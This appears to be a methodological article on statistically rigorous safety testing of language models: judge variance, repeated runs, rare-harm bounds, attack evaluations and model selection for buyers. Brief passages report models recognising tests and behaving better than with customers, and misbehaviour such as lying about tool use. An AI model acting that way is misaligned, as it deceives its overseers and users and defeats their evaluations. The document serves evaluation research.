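The designers must also decide whether to treat the models as a fixed set or as a sample. Either way, the test should include at least two model versions from each vendor. With only one, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the vendor or from that particular release.

The prompts should come from a source that has not been filtered by how models respond. OpenAI gave the Claude models an advantage when it replayed attacks that had worked on its own models. Filtering can also distort the comparison without favouring any vendor. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, Anand (2026) kept only the questions on which systems' scores differed most. In a pilot with 15 systems, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958,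 although the two sets of questions also differed in size.

### Repeat every combination of model and prompt

A test that collects only one response for each pairing of model and prompt cannot separate the model-by-prompt interaction from chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this chance variation in four small open-weight models, two of them from 2024. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). A judge sorted the responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew responses in more than one class.

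Fewer than a quarter of single results are wrong. A prompt whose response changes class only 1% of the time still has an 18% chance of showing a change in 20 runs. A single response matched the majority of the 20 in 92.4% of cases, the majority of three responses did so in 95.0%, and the majority of ten in 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three runs.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs but doesn't remove it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, the responses to 9.5% of prompts changed class between seeds at a temperature of zero, compared with 19.6% at a temperature of 1. A test should therefore use the temperature that users will get and repeat each prompt, even if that temperature is zero.

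Some of the instability came from the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, responses changed class on 32% of the prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B. With Claude 3.5 Haiku judging the same responses, the figure was 27%. The two judges agreed on 89% of responses according to the paper's cross-tabulation, but 91.7% according to its abstract.

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected up to ten verdicts on each attack prompt. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the attack success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower when all ten verdicts had to be "harmful" than when one was enough. The rate was the same under both rules when the judge's temperature was zero, so the difference came from the judge's randomness. The test set was small, and in some cases a single prompt accounted for ten percentage points of the rate.

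Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates the success rate, but much of the drop they report comes from requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. A response that the judge labels harmful nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of meeting that rule. The average of single verdicts is still a fair estimate of how often the judge would flag the responses. The paper's introduction also says that raising the judge's temperature inflates the success rate, but in its results the rate under the ten-verdict rule falls by 15 to 54 points. Setting the judge's temperature to zero avoids the problem of varying verdicts, though the repeated verdict can still be wrong.

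#### How many runs are enough

Estimating the rate in one cell takes dozens of runs, but estimating how much cells differ can take as few as two runs per cell, provided there are thousands of cells. Suppose each cell is run twice, 10% of all responses are harmful, and both responses are harmful in 7% of cells. If all cells had the same rate, both would be harmful in only 1% of them (0.10²). The excess, 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, is the variance of the true rates between cells. The total variance of a single response is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so stable differences between cells account for two thirds of it and chance for the rest. The averages for each model and each prompt then show how much of the 0.06 comes from models, from prompts and from their interaction.

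Each repeat must be a newly generated response. Anand's first set of repeated judgments seemed perfectly consistent because the service that relayed the requests had stored the earlier answers and returned identical copies in 99.8% of the repeated cells. Anand noticed only because the study had recorded each response's ID. A safety test that missed this would count all the chance variation as interaction between model and prompt.

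### Use several judges and check them against people

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions affects the measured rate of harmful output. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each response under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%.

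The wording of the judge's instructions had less effect on the models' ranking. DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places. Measured by sums of squares, the models account for 71% of the variation among the 72 published rates, the judge's instructions for 18%, and the interaction between the two for 11%. A study with a single version of the instructions could therefore identify DeepSeek as the worst of these models, but its estimate of DeepSeek's rate could be nearly three times as high as that of a study with a different version.

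Most of the movement between versions came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. That is enough to shift the overall average by about 10 points, and the average of the six models moved by 12. Copyright requests were also the least stable in Larsen's experiment. A test should either give judges a much more precise rule for these requests, such as how many words of a song a response may quote, or analyse them separately.

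#### Why more prompts cannot correct a judge

Suppose a judge mistakes one model's long, cautious answers for harmful ones, which raises that model's log-odds by 0.5 on every prompt. Testing ten times as many prompts would repeat the error ten times as often and leave the average just as wrong. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to work out how many questions and examiners a fair exam needs, expresses this as a formula. When every model receives the same prompts and the same judges, the error variance in a model's relative score is

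σ²(MP)/n_P + σ²(MJ)/n_J + σ²(MPJ)/(n_P × n_J) + σ²(E)/(n_P × n_J × n_R)

Here n_P, n_J and n_R are the numbers of prompts, judges and runs. The variance σ²(MP) comes from the interaction between model and prompt, σ²(MJ) from judges' bias for or against particular models, σ²(MPJ) from the three-way interaction and σ²(E) from chance. A judge's general strictness does not appear because it affects all the models equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) leaves shared effects out of its comparison of agents for the same reason.

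More prompts shrink every term except σ²(MJ)/n_J, which only more judges can reduce. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by that variance plus the error, so a value of 1 means no error. With one judge and unlimited prompts, it can rise no higher than

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MJ)]

If the variance between models is 1 and the variance from judges' leanings is 0.25, the highest possible coefficient is 0.80 with one judge and 0.92 with three.

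Anand measured this ceiling using about 350,000 judgments, with nine judges and up to 59 systems per set of questions. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.600. It rose to 0.798 after Anand dropped three judges that few people would choose today, including a deliberately weak one. Even with the better panel, a test with 30 questions needed five judges to reach 0.80. These figures measure the quality of answers rather than harm, so a safety test would need to estimate its own ceiling.

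Better instructions for judges can also raise the ceiling. Replacing a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers raised it from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Pairwise judging also doesn't produce a rate of harmful output, so it could only supplement verdicts on single responses.

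If only one judge scores the responses, its bias towards particular models and its unusual reactions to particular prompts will look like real differences between the models or the prompts. If several judges score every response, the analyst can estimate these effects and remove them.

#### How many judges, and which

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. The small effect of wording alone seems to contradict Zhang, whose main experiment used only one judge.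 A rewording may make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so that the effects cancel across a panel but remain in full with a single judge.

Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeated verdicts reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The paper recommends a small pilot with a wide range of judges to find the sources of variation before paying for the full test.

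Rotating judges, so that each scores an equal share of the responses, is cheaper still. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models on MT-Bench using a panel of five judges. When one randomly chosen judge scored everything, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated tests. Rotation cut this to 20% with the same number of verdicts. It is a good way to rank models on a small budget, but it leaves too little overlap between judges to measure their leanings precisely. A test that must separate those leanings from real differences between models should have every judge score every response.

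The designers should also fix the version of each judge for the whole test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared models using an automated auditor and judge. The model under test accounted for more variation than either the auditor or the judge, but the paper warns that replacing either one means validating the whole procedure again.

#### Checking with human labels

Agreement among judges can't show that they are right, and neither can some common measures of reliability. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so it barely distinguished the judge from a perfect one. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative,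 because it showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

In a safety test, people have to supply the correct labels. Harmful responses may be rare, so a random sample would contain few of them. It is more efficient to sample separately from the responses that the judges flagged and those that they passed. The corrected harmful-output rate is then

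(share flagged × share of those that people call harmful) + (share passed × share of those that people call harmful)

If the judges flag 10% of a model's responses, and people find harm in 80% of those and in 1% of the rest, the corrected rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 8.9%. The analyst should make this correction separately for each model, because judges can make different mistakes on different models.

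The responses that the judges pass limit how precisely the test can measure each model's rate of harmful output. If people check 200 of these responses and find nothing harmful, up to 1.5% of all passed responses could still be harmful. That hardly matters for a model with a measured rate of 20%, but a model measured at 1% could have a true rate more than twice as high.

### Set the standard for "more" in advance

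The analyst can now fit the crossed mixed-effects model, adding terms for judges, for judges' leanings towards particular models and prompts, and for each response. Without the response term, the standard errors would be too small, as they are in Van Doren and Ford's regression. The model variance should include differences between vendors and between versions from the same vendor. The prompt variance should include everything a reader of the exact prompt would know, such as its category and strategy.

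The main result is the prompt variance divided by the model variance, with a 95% interval. A ratio above 1 means that prompts vary more, but the estimate alone isn't enough to support that claim. The designers should commit to a decision rule before seeing the data. For example, they could claim that prompts vary more only if the whole interval is above 1, and that models vary more only if the whole interval is below 1. They should also specify whether the variances are measured in log-odds or percentages.

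The number of models largely determines what such a rule can detect. With 24 independent models and a few hundred prompts, the interval would exclude 1 only if the estimated ratio were above about 2, or below about 0.6, which would show that models vary more. If the 24 came from 12 vendors and models from the same vendor were almost identical, the thresholds would be about 2.9 and 0.5. Ford and colleagues found a ratio of about 2 with four models, so even a test with six times as many might not confirm it. Establishing a ratio of 1.5 would take about 60 independent models, but the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected came from only 36 developers.

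*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows that testing only a few models can leave the results very uncertain. It analyzed five models across several safety benchmarks and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. An overall safety score for these models could therefore be anywhere from almost worthless to quite reliable. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variation, so a model's rank depended heavily on which benchmark the testers used.

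### Compare predictions on held-out data

A variance ratio describes how much models and prompts differ. Someone with a log of responses may care more about how well the language model and the prompt each predict harm, which they can test directly by making predictions for data not used to fit the statistical model.

Log loss measures the quality of such predictions. If a predictor gives a probability p of harm, its loss is −ln(p) when the response is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. A 10% prediction has a loss of 0.11 if the response is harmless and 2.30 if it is harmful. A lower average loss means better predictions, and confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

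The test should compare four predictors:

- the model's name alone
- the prompt's features alone, such as its category, strategy and length
- both together
- both together with their interaction, so that a model can be weak on fraud but strong on weapons

A fifth, which always predicts the overall rate, provides a baseline.

For example, in the invented table that introduced the four meanings of prompt content, always predicting the overall rate of 40% gives an average log loss of 0.673. Knowing the model lowers the loss to 0.652 and knowing the exact prompt lowers it to 0.535, but knowing the category doesn't change it.

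If the test uses new prompts instead, there are no earlier responses to those exact prompts, so the model's name becomes the best predictor available.

A statistical model estimates a number for each label from the responses that carry that label. A label missing from the training data has no estimate, so the analyst can do no better than assign it the average. If the training data includes none of a vendor's models, their names therefore add nothing to the baseline. The table shows what each side can contribute under four ways of holding out data.

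| Held out | Available from the model's name | Available from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random single responses | The model's own record | The exact prompt's record |
| Whole requests | The model's own record | Category, strategy and other features |
| Each vendor's newer version | The vendor's earlier record | The exact prompt's record |
| Whole vendors | Nothing | The exact prompt's record |

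Only the first row compares the model and the prompt using full records for both. The other comparisons are unequal, but they match real situations, such as receiving an unfamiliar request or considering a new supplier. When whole vendors are held out, predictions could still use model features such as size or whether the weights are public, just as they use prompt categories when requests are held out.

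When holding out a request, the analyst must remove every version of it from the training data. If the plain request for a fake bank website stays in while the role-play version goes into the test, the training data already contains most of the answer.

Some software estimates predictive accuracy without a separate test set. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares statistical models of evaluation data using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which adjusts a model's fit for its flexibility. In its usual form, WAIC estimates how well a statistical model would predict more responses from the same systems and questions. It can therefore substitute for the first row of the table but not for the other three.

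The difference in log loss between two predictors needs an interval too. If the analyst holds out each of 12 vendors in turn, that interval has to be based on the 12 resulting differences, even if they are calculated from thousands of responses.

### Allow for rare harm

A model that produces no harmful output in a test may still produce it at a low rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none in 300 trials therefore puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate at about 1%. When no harmful outputs appear, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

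Repeated runs of the same prompt are not fully independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are three runs of each of 100 prompts, and outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 trials then carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 2%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate, before a test is run, which claims it could support. Suppose a vendor says it has halved a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test needs at least 458 independent prompts, with no failures, to make the lower rate ten times as plausible relative to the higher one as it was before the test. If the claimed reduction is from 0.1% to 0.05%, equally strong evidence requires about 4,600 prompts. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough to test the first claim but can provide almost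 no evidence about the second.

One failure doesn't always count against a model. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for 0.5%, because a 1% rate would produce about five. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is evidence for 0.1%.

Comparing models on rare harm is harder than bounding one model's rate of harmful output. Suppose two models each answer 300 prompts, and one fails three times while the other never fails. If the models were equally safe, all three failures would come from the same model a quarter of the time. A table full of such results would provide little information about how much models vary, and any estimate of that variation would depend mostly on the statistical assumptions.

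Designers can avoid this by including more prompts from dangerous categories, or with more effective attack strategies, than ordinary traffic contains. This doesn't favour any model as long as they set the proportions before seeing which models fail. They can then weight the results to match ordinary traffic when estimating how many harmful responses to expect.

More effective attacks can also replace some of the extra trials. In an example of Kaur's, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the unsafe model produces harmful output on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harmful output. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against both models can't help tell them apart, even if its success rate is high.

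The comparison between models and prompts should exclude campaigns that adapt to each model, because no two models receive the same text in them. These campaigns belong in a separate test that uses the same search method and number of tries for every model.

### A specimen design

The test covers 24 models, two versions from each of 12 vendors, and runs them through the vendors' own services at default settings. Every model receives the same short system prompt, so any effect of the prompt will come from the user's prompt rather than the system prompt.

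The designers draw 240 requests, 20 from each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, without first trying them on any model. Each request appears once in plain form and once with an attack strategy chosen at random from five that the designers fixed beforehand. Each model answers each of the resulting 480 prompts three times.

Three judge models from different vendors, each set to a temperature of zero, score every response. The designers choose the judges from six candidates after a pilot with 40 other prompts. The designers also write three wordings of the judges' instructions and use a different one for each of the three runs, so that each wording is used equally often for every model and every prompt.

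| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot responses | 6 models × 40 prompts × 3 runs | 720 |
| Pilot verdicts | 720 responses × 6 judges × 3 wordings | 12,960 |
| Main responses | 24 models × 480 prompts × 3 runs | 34,560 |
| Main verdicts | 34,560 responses × 3 judges | 103,680 |
| Total | | 151,920 |

A test of this size is practical, since Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 612,000 responses from their ten open-weight models alone. Human labeling would probably cost more than collecting the responses. Checking 100 flagged and 200 passed responses per model would mean reading 7,200 responses, which is 14,400 labels if two people read each one. The total would be somewhat lower if some models had fewer than 100 flagged responses.

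Each model gives 1,440 responses, so a model with a harmful-output rate of 1% would produce about 14 harmful ones. For a model that produced none, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.2% if all its responses were independent. The bound would be about 1.2% if responses to the same request always had the same outcome, because the effective sample size would then be the 240 requests.

The analysis produces one variance ratio and two main comparisons of predictions. One comparison holds out requests in ten groups of 24, and the other holds out each vendor in turn. For the predictions, a response counts as harmful if at least two of the three judges flag it.

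The test would show that prompts vary more than models if the whole interval for the ratio of prompt variance to model variance lies above 1, which would probably require an estimate of at least 2 to 3. It would show that models vary more if the whole interval lies below 1, which would require an estimate of about 0.5 or lower. If the interval includes 1, the test is inconclusive. That result wouldn't prove that models and prompts vary equally, because even an estimate of exactly 1 would be compatible with either varying about twice as much as the other.

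For new requests, the model's name or the prompt's features is the better predictor if it gives the lower log loss and the interval for the difference excludes zero. When the test holds out whole vendors, the model names can't beat the baseline, so that comparison can only show how well the prompts' records predict harmful output from an unfamiliar vendor's models.

The variance ratio and the predictions may support different answers. In Ford and colleagues' data, prompts varied about twice as much as models, but attack strategies and harm categories varied much less than models did. If the larger test showed the same pattern, prompts would vary more than models, but a model's name would probably predict the response to a new request better than the request's category and strategy would.

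## Choosing among deployed models

A company choosing a model needs to know how much the candidates differ in harmful output on the requests its users will send. This is true even if prompts account for most of the variation in harmful output, because users will send much the same requests to whichever model the company buys.

Hypothetical model X gives harmful responses to 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of adversarial ones, which users write to get past a model's safeguards. For hypothetical model Y, the rates are 3% and 5%. In a sum-of-squares breakdown, the type of prompt accounts for 49% of the variation among these four rates, the model for 19% and the interaction between them for 32%, but these shares don't show which model to buy.

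### The mix of traffic

If q is the share of traffic that is adversarial, Model X's average rate is 1 + 19q percent and Model Y's is 3 + 2q percent.

| Adversarial share | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 12% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The two models tie when q is 2/17, or about 12%. Model X is safer below that value and Model Y above it. A public test made up entirely of attacks corresponds to the last row, so it would favour Model Y by a wide margin, even though Model X would be safer for a company whose users almost never attack the model.

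A rough estimate of q, the adversarial share, is often enough. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen messages from the company's logs and find ten attacks, the 95% interval for q is about 0.5% to 1.8%, far below the value at which the models tie. The share could rise later, for instance if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the product, but it would have to rise about tenfold to change the choice.

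### Severity and refusals

These averages treat all harmful responses as equally bad. Suppose instead that a harmful response to an adversarial prompt does w times as much damage as one to an ordinary prompt. The models then tie when

q/(1 − q) = 2/(15w)

If w is 10, because the attackers want help with serious crimes, the tie falls to an adversarial share of 1.3%. If w is 0.5, the tie rises to 21%. W could be that low for a mental health service, where bad advice to a person in distress may matter more than an offensive joke that someone tricked the model into telling.

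Refusing harmless requests also counts as a loss. Suppose all the ordinary requests are harmless, and Model X refuses 3% of them and Model Y 8%. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 requests, counting a harmful response to an ordinary prompt as a loss of 1.

| Adversarial share | Severity weight (w) | Cost of a refusal | Model X | Model Y | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 12 | 30 | X |
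| 1% | 20 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Y |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 48 | 34 | Y |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 66 | X |

With 20% adversarial traffic and equal severity, refusals change the choice only if each one is more than 0.35 times as bad as a harmful response. That is plausible if the harm is mild rudeness, but not if it is help with a violent crime. Refusals matter more when the models are nearly equally harmful. Since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, many buyers will face this trade-off.

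### How well test rates predict rates in use

These calculations are only as accurate as the rates they use. Under a rule Kaur borrows from medicine, a proxy supports claims about a real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Few studies have checked whether proxies for harmful output meet this rule, because vendors hold most of the records of real use.

The main evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After the newer model was released, the same graders measured the rates in real traffic. The study used about 1.3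 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously drawn bad responses. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covered nine categories and three updates, so it included at most 27 changes, and the true figure for challenging prompts could easily be a third or nearly three quarters. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model with a lower attack success rate will do less harm in ordinary use.

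Replayed conversations also gave usable estimates of the rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the setup had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

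Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. A buyer using WildChat to choose between two models would pick the better one 63.9% of the time. Its estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, but about one in 20 was wrong by a factor of more than 11. For six categories connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

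Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that had also been through Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). But two tests can agree without either predicting harm in use. OpenAI had no real-traffic rates for its competitors' models, so nobody in these studies could check a comparison between vendors, which many buyers need. The ChatGPT data also left out enterprise customers and companies that use the models through the API.

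A small pilot by NIST (2025) suggests that a test with fixed prompts can understate or overstate risk. Testers tried AI applications with a few fixed prompts and in realistic conversations, then used annotators' labels to calculate a risk score out of 10 for each. A travel planner scored 0.7 on the fixed prompts and 3.1 in realistic use, while a meal planner scored 6.3 and 3.6. The fixed set had only five prompts for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, and the scores covered usefulness as well as broken rules, so they are weak evidence about harm. They still show that a handful of prompts can give a buyer a very different score from realistic use.

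### Official guidance on testing before purchase

Buyers have little official advice on measuring harmful output, and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026. It lists procurement as one use for benchmark results but says that consistent practices for running such tests are only beginning to emerge.

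The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. *Best Practice* recommends matching the test to the conditions of use and scoring every model by the same criteria. But it is written for third-party testing organisations, and it does not cover tests of safeguards and refusals, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to behave a certain way, or the interpretation of results. A buyer comparing rates of harmful output needs most of these. For business objectives, the Network refers readers to a Singapore government starter kit for testing whole applications.

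The most direct link to purchasing is in the US government. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal staff can use them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA also plans checklists for other agencies and hands-on tests within real federal work. According to FedScoop, a model must go through three evaluations before agencies can try it on USAi, covering safety (such as hate speech), answer quality and red teaming.

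A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to what a buyer needs. It invited comments until October 6, 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework has four stages and helps organisations build tests around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Advice on what to do after purchase is no more developed. In a NIST report on monitoring deployed systems, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices and validated methods as nascent.

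### A selection procedure

A buyer can first use public results to rule out models that do far worse than the rest on relevant kinds of harm. Small gaps are not a good reason to reject a model, since they may disappear or reverse on the buyer's own traffic. The buyer should also check that the published test used the same service and safeguards the buyer would get.

The next step is to test the remaining two to four candidates as the company would deploy them, with its own system prompt, tools and filters. If the company has logs and privacy rules allow their use, the ordinary prompts should be a random sample of recent messages, each with the preceding conversation. A company launching a new product can collect ordinary prompts in a small pilot.

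Real messages are also less likely to look like a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but nearly all of the conventional evaluations. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers.

Testing an agent requires more care, because it could delete real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

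The buyer should test adversarial prompts separately, because a random sample of messages may contain few. For the hypothetical Models X and Y, about 75 adversarial prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 20% and 5%. Having the same chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 3% on ordinary prompts would take about 770 prompts. Both figures assume that both models receive the same prompts and fail independently.

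#### Comparing paired responses

The buyer can then compare the models' responses prompt by prompt. Suppose two finalists each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both respond harmlessly to 940 and harmfully to 20, only the first is harmful on 28, and only the second on 12. Their rates are 4.8% and 3.2%. The difference of 1.6 percentage points comes entirely from the 40 prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't, and its standard error is

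√(28 + 12 − 16²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.63 percentage points

The 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 2.8 points, so the second model is probably safer on prompts like these. If each model had answered a different set of 1,000 prompts, the same rates would have given an interval of −0.1 to 3.3 points, which includes zero.

Human reviewers should read both responses to each of the 40 prompts, because a few mistakes by the judge there could change the result. They should also check a sample of the rest, in case the judge missed harm in one or both responses. The buyer can then weight the differences between the models on ordinary and adversarial prompts by each type's share of traffic, and adjust for the severity of harm and for refusals. If different plausible weights for severity and refusals favour different models, the test hasn't settled which is better, and the buyer can reasonably choose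 on price or speed.

#### Pinning and retesting

If the vendor offers a dated version, the company should pin it, meaning its software requests that version rather than the newest one. The company should keep its test prompts and rerun them before moving to a new version, adding recent attacks because old ones may no longer work. It should also retest whenever it changes the system prompt, the tools or a filter.

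Some checks should also run on a schedule. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts during the deployments may explain part of this, but a company that measured the rate only at launch would have missed the variation, whatever the cause.

### Changing the instructions or adding a filter

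A company that already uses Model X and receives 20% adversarial traffic could reduce its harmful-output rate from 4.8% to 3.4% by switching to Model Y. If it instead kept Model X and added a filter that caught 80% of harmful responses, the rate would fall to about 1%. If the filter also blocked 1% of harmless responses, it would stop about 38 harmful responses and 10 harmless ones in every 1,000.

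Adding the same filter to Model Y would reduce its rate to about 0.7%. If the filter catches the same share of each model's harmful responses, the models still tie at 12% adversarial traffic, but the gap between them at other traffic levels shrinks to a fifth. Switching may then no longer be worthwhile. The company would need to test the filter's 80% catch rate on real attacks, since a trick that gets past the model, such as writing in code, may also get past the filter.

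Better instructions are worth trying first when the failures share a cause that a rule could address, such as an agent never checking whether a user has permission. In the tool-call experiment described earlier, rewriting the system prompt helped most of the models more than switching to another of the tested models would have. But the system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment mainly made models more likely to refuse requests of all kinds. If a model already refuses too many harmless requests and still answers harmful ones, switching models is likely to help more than a stricter prompt.

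For agents, ordinary software can block a forbidden action even when the model attempts it. When Cartagena and Teixeira added such blocks, all six models leaked less personal information, although they attempted forbidden calls as often as before. The blocks stop only the actions that someone thought to forbid, so a model that makes fewer attempts is still safer.

### Relying on a vendor's record

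Testing is expensive, so a small company may prefer to buy from a vendor whose earlier models were safe. Some evidence supports this. In the comparisons of successive versions described earlier, the previous version's rate predicted a model's rate better than the average of all the older models did. Williams and colleagues found something similar within OpenAI's series. Across the 20 categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked about as well overall as replaying conversations.

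A model's record is least useful when an update changes the model's behaviour, which is when the buyer most needs a warning. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations gave a better estimate than the record did. The OpenAI result also concerns one vendor's models over time, so it provides no evidence that past rates can identify the safer of two vendors.

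Another objection is that a vendor's record describes other people's traffic. The vendor often chooses the tests, runs them with its own settings and decides what to publish, so a good record may not carry over to a product with different users, tools and instructions. A buyer's own test avoids these problems, but it can't measure rare harm. Running 1,000 prompts without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, while OpenAI says its replay method can measure misbehaviour as rare as one in 200,000 messages.

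For rare harms, a vendor's record may be the best evidence if the vendor publishes rates from real use. A buyer can ask whether the vendor forecast those rates before release and how close the forecasts came. For more common harms, the record can help a buyer shortlist models, but a paired test on the buyer's own traffic is a better basis for the final choice.
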